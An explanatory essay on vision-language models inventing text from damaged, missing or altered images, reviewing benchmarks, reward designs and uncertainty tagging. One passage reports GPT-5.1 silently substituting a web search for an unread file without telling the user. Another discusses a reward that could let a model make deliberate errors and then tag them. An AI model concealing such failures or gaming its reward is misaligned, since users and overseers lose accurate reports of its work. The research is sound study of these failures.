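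Software created the damage by locating each character of the answer and blurring or covering some of them. GPT-4o and a large Qwen model each classified a crop of every damaged character as visible or not, and a person settled any disagreement. Cropping is a sensible precaution because it stops the models from inferring a character from the rest of the word. But no person would have reviewed the cases where both models made the same mistake.

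Each character gets one of three labels: clear, partly hidden but still recognisable, or unrecognisable. A model should copy clear and partly hidden characters, marking the partly hidden ones as damaged, and leave a gap for unrecognisable ones. In the researchers' example, the word "Beautiful" has a partly hidden "e", a completely hidden "t" and "i", and six clear letters.

In one test image, damage hides the second digit of the carbohydrate value on a nutrition label. A small Qwen model answered "54.1g", guessing the 4 from ten possible digits. The model that He and colleagues trained wrote the 5, a marker for a hidden character, and ".1g". On another label, GPT-4o correctly gave the sodium value as "224mg", but He and colleagues count this as a failure because GPT-4o did not say that the middle 2 was partly hidden.

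The score has three parts, one each for the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final answer. All three use the same measure:

similarity = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer string

Suppose a model writes "Beautiful" and marks no letters as damaged or missing. It lists nine clear letters when there were six, for a similarity of 1 − 3/9 = 0.67. It scores 0 on the second part because it doesn't list the damaged "e". The final answer should have had two gaps, so it scores 1 − 2/9 = 0.78. If the three parts count equally, the average is 0.48, compared with 1 for a correctly marked answer.

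Under this rule, even a correct guess loses points. That makes sense for a carbohydrate value but is rather strict for "Beautiful", because no other English word fits. If the word is left as a gap, someone searching the transcriptions for it won't find it. An archive could treat each gap as a wildcard in searches, but people would still have to look at the scan to fill it in.

### Comparing answers to the same question

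He and colleagues used these scores to train a Qwen2.5-VL model with 7 billion parameters. Their method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, which means that the model tries out answers and training makes the better ones more likely. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares each one's reward with the average of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

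Suppose the model gives four answers about the damaged word. Three read "Beautiful" without marks and score 0.48 each, while the fourth has the correct marks and scores 1. The mean is 0.61 and the standard deviation is about 0.23. The marked answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58, so training makes marked answers more likely. A further term in the formula keeps the model from moving too far from where it started.

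If all four answers had been unmarked, each would have earned 0.48. Every advantage would be zero, so the model would learn nothing from the question. A model that never leaves gaps therefore can't learn to leave them from rewards alone, so the researchers first trained the model to imitate examples, which they made by printing words in random fonts and damaging them. DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, wrote the reasoning for these examples from descriptions of the images.

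These are the average scores on KIE-HVQA in per cent:

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.77 | 33.73 | 26.17 | 26.56 |
| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 | 30.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 | 35.03 |
| Trained Qwen, imitation only | 49.65 | 57.25 | 49.72 | 52.20 |
| Trained Qwen, imitation and rewards | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 | 58.05 |

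The trained model beat GPT-4o by about 28 points, the figure He and colleagues emphasise. It beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the other models, by 23 points. Imitation had already given it a 22-point lead over GPT-4o, and the rewards added about six points. The rewards for different kinds of character all contributed. When the researchers rewarded only clear characters, the model scored 44.15% on unclear ones instead of 61.34%.

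He and colleagues call their measure hallucination-free accuracy, but it also depends on whether a model follows an unusual format. GPT-4o can't have misread three quarters of the clear characters, because it scored 163 out of 200 on ordinary information-extraction questions from OCRBench, not far behind the trained model's 183. GPT-4o's score for clear characters was even lower than its score for unclear ones, which suggests that it often failed to sort characters into the required lists. The trained model had practised this sorting, partly on receipts from the same collection as the test. Its lead over GPT-4o was smallest on the generated cards, at 14.5 points.

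The paper's table lists identical scores for two Qwen models of very different sizes, so one row is probably a copying mistake. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so we can infer little from their scores about how current models would do. The before-and-after comparison still shows that a small model can learn to mark gaps while its score on ordinary documents stays almost the same (182 before, 183 after).

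### Pairs of original and damaged documents

*Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger benchmark, DocHallu, to study where these errors begin. The benchmark covers three tasks and contains 2,671 pairs of images, each with an original document and a damaged copy. The researchers use "perceptual hallucination" for cases in which the damage has removed information but the model reports it as if it were visible. The model's answer for the original shows whether it could read that item before the damage.

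Every model tested hallucinated text it couldn't read, and did so more often with numbers than with words. One likely reason is that words are more redundant. If a letter is missing from "pres_ription", the other letters determine it, but the digits around a gap in an account number usually don't. On invoices and prescriptions, the errors are therefore most common in the numbers, which people most need to get right.

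Hwang and colleagues then used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. They found that hallucinations were strongly associated with errors introduced in the vision encoder, which the decoder could amplify. This challenges the exam argument, because if the encoder passes on a blurred 3 as a fairly clear 8, the decoder has little information showing that the digit was unclear, and no scoring rule would make it leave a gap.

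The strength of this challenge depends on what the researchers patched. Copying the encoder's output for the original image into the run with the damaged image gives the decoder the missing text, so the answer should improve whichever component caused the guess. The experiment would be more convincing if it compared damaged characters that the model guessed with those it left out.

To remedy this, the researchers had a language model filter the answers afterwards. In the best case, the filter kept 88% of hallucinations from reaching the user, but the average was 36%, so nearly two thirds still got through. These percentages also don't show how many correct values the filter removed, which would determine how much checking it saves.

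### Accuracy on damaged images is not caution

A model may do well on damaged images because it reads them better or because it guesses better. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, do not try to distinguish the two, but their benchmark, OCR-Robust, shows how much damage current models can withstand. It has 812 questions, 482 of them about documents, receipts, signs and similar images, and 330 about charts, tables and geometry diagrams. The researchers damaged the images with two types of blur, a wavy distortion, artificial snow and a shift between the colour channels, each at three strengths.

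For each of 18 systems, they divided the accuracy under the worst of the 15 conditions by the accuracy on clean images. On average, the systems kept 82.6% of their accuracy on the document set and 67.6% on the charts and diagrams. Multiplying this ratio by the clean score gives the accuracy that remained, in per cent:

| Model | Documents, clean | Documents, worst | Charts, clean | Charts, worst |
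|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7 | 74.3 | 71.5 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7 | 59.7 | 71.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 79.7 | 69.7 | 78.2 | 48.8 |

The Qwen model was the best of the three on clean charts and the worst on damaged ones, so testing only on clean images would have led to the wrong choice for damaged charts. Separating reading from reasoning didn't help either. When a document VLM extracted the text and passed it to GPT-5.1, accuracy on clean documents was 52.9%, compared with 60.6% when GPT-5.1 was given the image itself.

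In a small trial with GPT-5.1, coarse pixels and snow together lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, nearly twice the sum of their separate effects. Photographs of real receipts often have several faults at once, so tests with one kind of damage at a time may overstate how well models read them.

OCR-Robust uses the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues criticise. It instructed models to output only the answer, and a model that said it couldn't read a value would have scored zero. The main test also left out coarse pixelation because the characters became unrecognisable. This is reasonable for a test of reading, but it excludes the cases in which a model should admit a gap. An archive could use the results to choose a model for poor scans, but not to find out how often that model invents text when a scan is illegible.

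### Keeping the guess but marking it

Leaving a gap discards a guess that might be right. Guan, Lin and colleagues instead train a model to transcribe everything and tag the parts it is likely to have got wrong (*Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, ICLR 2026). A reader can then accept the untagged text and check the rest against the scan.

According to the Paper Notes summary of *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, a model should tag text only where its own transcription is wrong, however blurred the image is. This rule differs from the labels in KIE-HVQA. A model that correctly completes "Beautiful" from context, for example, should not tag the word. This avoids needless gaps, but the model may have inferred an untagged word rather than read it.

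To make the first training examples, the researchers ran an untrained model on damaged pages, compared its output with the correct text and put tags around its mistakes. A model that imitates these examples learns where it tends to go wrong. If text is missing, the nearest word gets the tag. GRPO then improves the tagging with a reward for each page:

reward = (1 − e) + 0.9 × e × F

Here e is the error rate and F measures the quality of the tags on a scale from 0 to 1. F combines precision, the share of tagged text that is wrong, with recall, the share of wrong text that has a tag, and gives precision more weight. Suppose that a fifth of the words on a page are wrong:

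| Tags | F | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 |
| Around the whole page | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| 80% precision, 60% recall | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Around exactly the wrong words | 1 | 0.98 |

Tagging everything scores hardly better than tagging nothing, because four fifths of the tagged words are right, but careful tagging scores much higher. The factor 0.9 is meant to discourage a model from making easy mistakes on purpose and then tagging them. A page with perfect tags scores 1 − 0.1e, so every error still lowers its score. When the researchers replaced 0.9 with 1, the tagging score rose but accuracy fell to 76.7%, because the model began making extra errors. Another rule halves the credit for tags if the output is much too long or too short. Without it, the model shortened its transcriptions.

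Paper Notes says the factor ensures that extra errors never raise the reward, but this is true only if tag quality stays the same. A page of complete nonsense inside one pair of tags has an error rate of 1 and perfect tags, so its reward would be 0.90, higher than that of the page with everything tagged in the table. The model evidently did not learn to do this in training, since its accuracy was 83.9%, almost the same as the 84.0% of a version without tags. This is probably because it started from good transcriptions and stayed close to them.

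The test, Blur-OCR, consists of 2,048 artificially damaged images of text from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. These are the tagging scores by word, where F1 gives precision and recall equal weight:

| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.039 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.163 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.205 |
| Entropy of an untrained Qwen model | 0.410 |
| Disagreement among five models | 0.491 |
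| Trained Qwen model | 0.685 |

The commercial models date from 2025 or earlier and were not trained with these tags. The trained model needed imitation as well as rewards. With rewards alone, its F1 was about 0.01 because it almost never produced a tag that training could reward.

The model tagged 62% of its wrong words, and its F1 of 0.685 implies a precision of about 77%. In 1,000 words of similar quality, about 161 would be wrong. The model would tag roughly 130 words, of which 100 would be wrong. A reader who checked only the tagged words, about an eighth of the text, would find most of the errors. But about 61 of the 870 untagged words, or 7%, would also be wrong, and readers might trust those words too much because they have no tag.

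The results may also somewhat overstate how well the models would do on archival documents. Language models have probably seen many Project Gutenberg books in training, which makes their guesses more accurate than they would be for an unpublished letter or a police report.

Entropy, the fourth method in the table, takes less work because it requires no training. It measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible tokens. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, while a choice of 99% against 1% has 0.08 bits. In *Entropy Heat-Mapping*, Kaltchenko (2025) calculated the entropy along GPT-4o's transcriptions of scanned mathematical pages and found that most errors lay in high-entropy regions. The set of pages was small and hand-picked. A long passage may also have high entropy because its wording is hard to predict, so some of the flagged text will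 be correct.

### Withholding doubtful readings

The check by Gong and colleagues compares readings of slightly shifted images. It withholds doubtful text and sends it to a person or a stronger system. Engineers have studied this kind of selective acceptance since at least 1970. It involves a trade-off between coverage, the share of readings the system releases, and risk, the error rate among those readings.

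Some methods use a sample with known answers to choose a threshold that keeps the expected error below a set level, provided that later documents resemble the sample. Gong and colleagues report only the risk they measured, without such a guarantee. About one of the 2,685 readings released from one small VLM was a runaway output. A standard calculation from that count gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.18%, but this applies only to similar pictures of single words, so a collection of faded invoices would need its own sample.

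The main drawback is computing time, since five readings take 4.5 times as long as one. Seven took 6.3 times as long and made almost no difference. The check also adds a moderate amount of human checking. Of 3,000 pictures, it withheld about 315, and the model had read only about 42 of those correctly, so a reviewer would seldom waste effort. For two better models, it withheld only 4% to 5% of the same pictures.

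It caught far fewer ordinary errors. The small model misread about 900 of the pictures. About 273 of those misreadings were withheld, and the other 626, or seven in ten, reached the user. A stricter setting, which requires all the usable readings to agree, released no runaway output on these pictures but withheld about a third of them. On another set, about one in 1,100 of the readings it released was still runaway output.

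Requiring exact agreement on a whole page would be impractical, because five readings of 300 words will nearly always differ somewhere. Gong and colleagues suggest aligning longer texts by region first. An archive could then withhold a single line or field of an invoice and keep the rest.

### Mistakes on clear print

All of these remedies rely on signs of damage in the document or doubt in the model, and there may be neither when a model changes a legible word. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* distinguishes this case from KIE-HVQA, where the damage hides characters but does not alter them. A model can learn from KIE-HVQA to recognise that evidence is missing. But when a typist has written *avejas* for *abejas*, every letter is visible, so there is no gap to mark. The reward for clear characters would penalise correcting the word, but only if the training documents contained misspellings, and receipts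 and identity cards have few.

Shifting the image slightly probably wouldn't help either. If a model writes "dolphin" for "dolphiin" because there is a dolphin beside the sign, it will most likely do so in all five versions, and the check will accept the word. An entropy check would also miss the error when the model is confident of its correction. A language model that filters the output without seeing the page wouldn't flag the normal spelling.

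Uncertainty tags are more promising because they are placed according to the model's errors rather than visible damage. If the training pages included legible misspellings, the first stage would tag the words that the model had corrected, and the model could learn which kinds of word it tends to change. This is still untested, since Guan and colleagues trained on damaged images of ordinary text. The model might also learn to tag every unusual word, which would give a reviewer more to check.

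Selective acceptance might work better with a different change to the image. Models rewrote misspelt signs less often when the surroundings were hidden, so a system could read each important name or number once on the full page and once in a crop, and withhold it if the two readings differ. This would require an extra run for each name or number and would miss any word the model changes the same way both times.

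## Missing images and altered logos: the same failure outside transcription

On a damaged page, a model has some visual evidence and often invents the rest. Researchers have also tested two more extreme situations. In one, they ask about an image without sending it, so the model has no visual evidence. In the other, the image is clear but shows something unusual, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes. In both situations, models have often answered with what such an image would typically show.

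### Questions about deleted charts

In August 2025, OpenAI published a test that used questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers, with all the images removed. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, its older reasoning model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with thinking turned on.

OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), describes the training behind this improvement. OpenAI gave the model tasks that it could not complete, including questions about missing images, and rewarded it for saying so. This reward removes the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe. But the test closely resembled the training, so the 9% may not apply to other kinds of missing evidence. On AbstentionBench, which contains many kinds of unanswerable question, GPT-5 declined 53% of the questions it should have declined,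 only slightly more than o3's 44%.

The next two models did worse with missing images. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from December, reports how often they tried to answer:

| Output instructions | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54.0% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to strict instructions such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to mention a missing image. That explains the 35-point gap between GPT-5.2's rates under strict and lenient instructions, but not the 20-point rise under lenient ones. The share of ordinary ChatGPT responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, so GPT-5.2 had not become less honest in general. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has no section on missing images.

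The effect of strict instructions matters for transcription because people often ask for only the text of a page. If a model follows that request literally, it can't report that it never received the page.

Anthropic runs a similar test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes 500 prompts that mention an absent attachment or contain an unfilled placeholder. Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing content 93.8% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 91.8%, according to *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026). The article then mistakenly calls these hallucination rates of around 90%. The prompts differ from OpenAI's, so the figures don't show which company's models are better.

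### What models describe when there is no image

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, studied what such answers contain. They wrote 200 questions about X-rays, handwriting, birds, circuit diagrams and other images, then sent the questions without images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models described such details 90% to 100% of the time. The instruction was meant to encourage accuracy, but it also implied that there was an image.

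GPT-5 judged the answers, counting each one as an invention unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. A refusal for some other reason would therefore count as an invention, so the rates may be somewhat too high.

Some of the questions were about text. When told to transcribe a handwritten note, Gemini 3 Pro wrote "Remember to check the expiration date of the milk before drinking it," and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote "T.P.—I'm sorry, I'm just not strong enough." When asked for a number plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave "BYR 3342" and added that it was from Texas. The same model described a newspaper in Spanish at one setting, naming *El País* as one of the mastheads, and a Chinese newspaper at another.

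The models produced these passages from the question alone. The content is typical of the kind of image in question, and the format is usually right. An invented floor plan showed a church with a nave, a vestry and a pulpit, and an invented chest X-ray came with a radiologist's list of findings. The details are specific, such as a crowd of exactly ninety-eight people. They also vary between models, as did the words that VLMs supplied for the unreadable patch in the Uruguayan files. When three models were asked the same question about a celestial object, one answered Saturn, another Mars and the third the Moon.

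Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images without attaching any, 200 times for each of five kinds of image, and it often named a serious disease. "Normal" was one of the most common answers, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, were more common in total. Disease may be the typical answer because published medical images usually illustrate one. The prompt also asked for a "final diagnosis" and falsely stated that it came with one attachment, so an ordinary failed upload might produce fewer alarming answers.

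Models don't always invent what they can't see. *Seeing Is Solving* tested six models on 376 mathematics problems that require a figure. Without the figure, the models overwhelmingly refused to answer. The difference from transcription may be partly that a model can't calculate an answer when a length is missing, whereas a handwritten note could contain almost any text. The prompts and models also differed.

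### Files that never reach the model

An assistant can also give a correct answer without disclosing that it failed to read the document. One user gave ChatGPT, running GPT-5.1, a scanned magazine article and asked for quotations. The model's reasoning showed that it had failed to extract the text and had searched the web for the article instead. It returned two short quotations without mentioning the problem. Both were in the article, so checking them would not have revealed that the model had never read the file. Another person's web browser recognised the text automatically, so the scan was legible.

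This is only one case, but it supports the objection that the surrounding software, rather than the model, often causes the failure. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (2026), an essay credited to Claude and published by Hetzscholdt, lists several ways this happens. An upload can fail without an error message, a scanned PDF may have no stored text, and software may cut off a long file. The model is then asked to analyse a document but receives little or none of it.

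A model can often detect that the document is missing, though the objection is right about why it is missing. If no image arrives, the decoder's input contains no visual tokens, and GPT-5's low rate on CharXiv shows that a model can learn to respond to their absence. Inventing an answer instead is therefore a failure of the model.

The software can make missing material harder to notice. Asadi and colleagues found that public chatbots described non-existent images less often than the same models did when other software accessed them directly. Adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" removed the difference. If software drops the last 20 pages of a 60-page file, the remaining text may give no sign that anything is missing. In that case, only the software can report the problem. An archive could guard against this by checking that every request contains an image and that the number of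 pages sent matches the number received.

Another safeguard is to ask the same question with and without the image and compare the answers. If they hardly differ, the model may not have used the image. Asadi and colleagues report that a system for heart images, which included this kind of comparison, stopped describing absent images altogether and remained equally accurate. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses the same comparison to label answers a model gives when it has the image, then tests whether the label can be predicted from the model's internal states. The label is only a rough guide, because when an image is typical, a model that uses it carefully may still give the answer it would have guessed without it.

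### Extra legs and a fourth stripe

To separate looking from guessing, researchers can make the expected answer wrong. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered familiar things in ways that a person could count. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five models answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. These are their average scores in the main test:

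| Subject | What the researchers changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Added a leg | 2.12% |
| Game boards | Added or removed a row or column | 2.26% |
| Logos | Changed the number of stripes, circles or other parts | 6.13% |
| Flags | Added or removed a star or stripe | 9.25% |
| Patterned grids | Made one cell break the pattern | 22.44% |
| Chess positions | Removed or replaced a piece | 26.25% |
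| Optical illusions | Reversed the correct answer in half the images | 50.87% |

The seven scores average 17.05%. The illusions raise the average because they are yes-or-no questions and half the images are unaltered. Without the illusions, the average is 11.4%.

Most of the wrong answers were the ones that the familiar version would lead a model to expect, such as four legs for a five-legged puma. Vo and colleagues report that 75.70% of answers were of this kind. This is a share of all answers, not of errors. The share of errors is higher, at about 85% if one leaves out the illusions:

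75.3% expected answers ÷ 88.6% wrong answers ≈ 85%

Poor counting would produce a wider spread of wrong numbers, so the language prior probably had a large influence. Adding the brand or subject's name to the altered image lowered accuracy by a further two to six points. The expectation can also come from the image itself. The researchers invented the patterned grids, so no model could have memorised them, yet 43.45% of answers followed the pattern in the neighbouring cells. A column of figures in an old account book might mislead a model in a similar way.

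When Vo and colleagues then removed the backgrounds, accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of expected answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. Hiding the surroundings had also reduced rewriting on misspelt signs. But accuracy rose by only 21 points while expected answers fell by about 41, so other wrong answers made up nearly half of the difference. The models evidently had trouble counting, in addition to strongly expecting a particular answer.

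To test whether the visual evidence was good enough, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the output of vision encoders, and it counted legs with 95.26% accuracy. They conclude that the encoders had captured the extra leg and the language model had overridden it. This is plausible, but the classifier was trained specifically to count legs, and a decoder may not be able to use the same information as easily. Training the classifier also requires access to a model's internal states, which the makers of the five main models do not provide, so the result must come from other models' encoders.

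Some images may also have been hard to read. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%. The models scored 0.44% on car logos but 17.57% on the larger logos on shoes. But image resolution made little difference.

Asking the models to check their answers or rely only on the image hardly helped. Accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of about 40%, then fell. Models may reason longest about the hardest images, so this doesn't prove that too much reasoning causes mistakes. Two models trained to count, Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, had a mean accuracy of 36.02%.

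Vo and colleagues found similar behaviour in the newer GPT-5 and Grok 4. These models also date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2 would do.

### How the three situations differ

Bayes' rule connects these tests with partial reading. Without an image, the output depends only on the language prior, whereas on a partly legible page it also depends on the image. Clear evidence of an altered logo should outweigh the prior unless the prior is very strong, which it may be for Adidas because four-striped versions of its logo are so rare. If the prior favours three stripes by 10,000 to 1 and the evidence reaching the decoder favours four by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds still favour three by 10 to 1.

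The same formula describes all three situations, but they call for different responses and different remedies:

| Situation | Correct response | What has helped |
|---|---|---|
| No image | Report that it is missing | Rewarding models for admitting this |
| Partly legible page | Copy what is clear and mark the gaps | More visual detail, and training with gaps |
| Clear but unusual image | Report what it shows | Hiding the surroundings |

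Vo's results probably exaggerate how often a model would replace clearly printed text with the expected text. Counting requires a model to find every leg or stripe and keep a total, whereas copying a word does not. Even the worst model in Cheng, Wu and Chang's test of misspelt signs wrote the expected word less often than the models in Vo's tests gave the expected answer.

### What a correct answer proves

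The perfect scores on unaltered images are little evidence that the models used the images if they could have answered correctly without them. For example, a model can correctly answer that a puma has four legs without counting the legs in the picture.

Many benchmarks meant to measure vision contain such questions. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images, and divided each score without images by the score with them. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. This ratio can be misleading because it doesn't account for lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has only yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would score 50%. A model that scored 75% with the images and guessed at random without them would appear to keep two thirds of its accuracy.

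Luck does not explain everything, however. The paper also gives the number of correct answers without images on three multiple-choice benchmarks, which cover microscopy (MicroVQA), medicine (MedXpertQA-MM) and academic subjects (MMMU-Pro). These are the resulting percentages:

| Benchmark | Random guessing | GPT-5.1, no images | GPT-5.1, images | Gemini 3 Pro, no images | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
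| MicroVQA | 20 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 32.1 | 68.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 20 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 37.9 | 77.8 |
| MMMU-Pro | 25 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 44.6 | 81.0 |

Without the images, both models still did much better than random guessing, though the images clearly helped. Asadi and colleagues write that, in every case, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that images added. The table shows the opposite for Gemini 3 Pro on the first two benchmarks. On MicroVQA, for example, it scored 32.1 without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

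A model can do well without images by learning patterns in the questions. The researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of chest X-rays, with the images removed. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading VLMs and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had evidently learned to infer many of the answers from the wording of the benchmark's questions, so its score doesn't mean that it could diagnose a patient.

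Telling a model that the image is missing can hide this problem. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks in the table when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. They suggest that the model reasons differently when it assumes that an image exists. The new prompt also asked for a written reason, which may have affected the scores too. Even so, benchmark designers who look for weak questions by asking a model to guess may miss some.

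The proposed remedy, B-Clean, deletes every question that any of the models under comparison answered correctly without the image. With GPT-5.1 and two Gemini models, this removed 74% to 77% of the questions on the three benchmarks. Many of those questions were probably sound. If three models each guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on nearly half the questions:

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

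Cleaning leaves only questions that all three models answered wrongly without the image, so a model that repeated its earlier answers would score zero. On the cleaned version of MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, slightly less than random guessing. It may often have kept the answer suggested by the text even when it had the image, though the remaining questions may also have been very difficult.

Publishing scores both with and without images would make it unnecessary to delete good questions. Altered images are a stricter test because they make the expected answer wrong. For transcription, deleting the whole page would reveal little, since a model can't guess a page's contents from a request to copy it. A better test would show the model the title and first few lines and cover the rest. Any later lines it wrote correctly would have come from memory or inference, and any false ones would show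 what it invents when it has read only the beginning.
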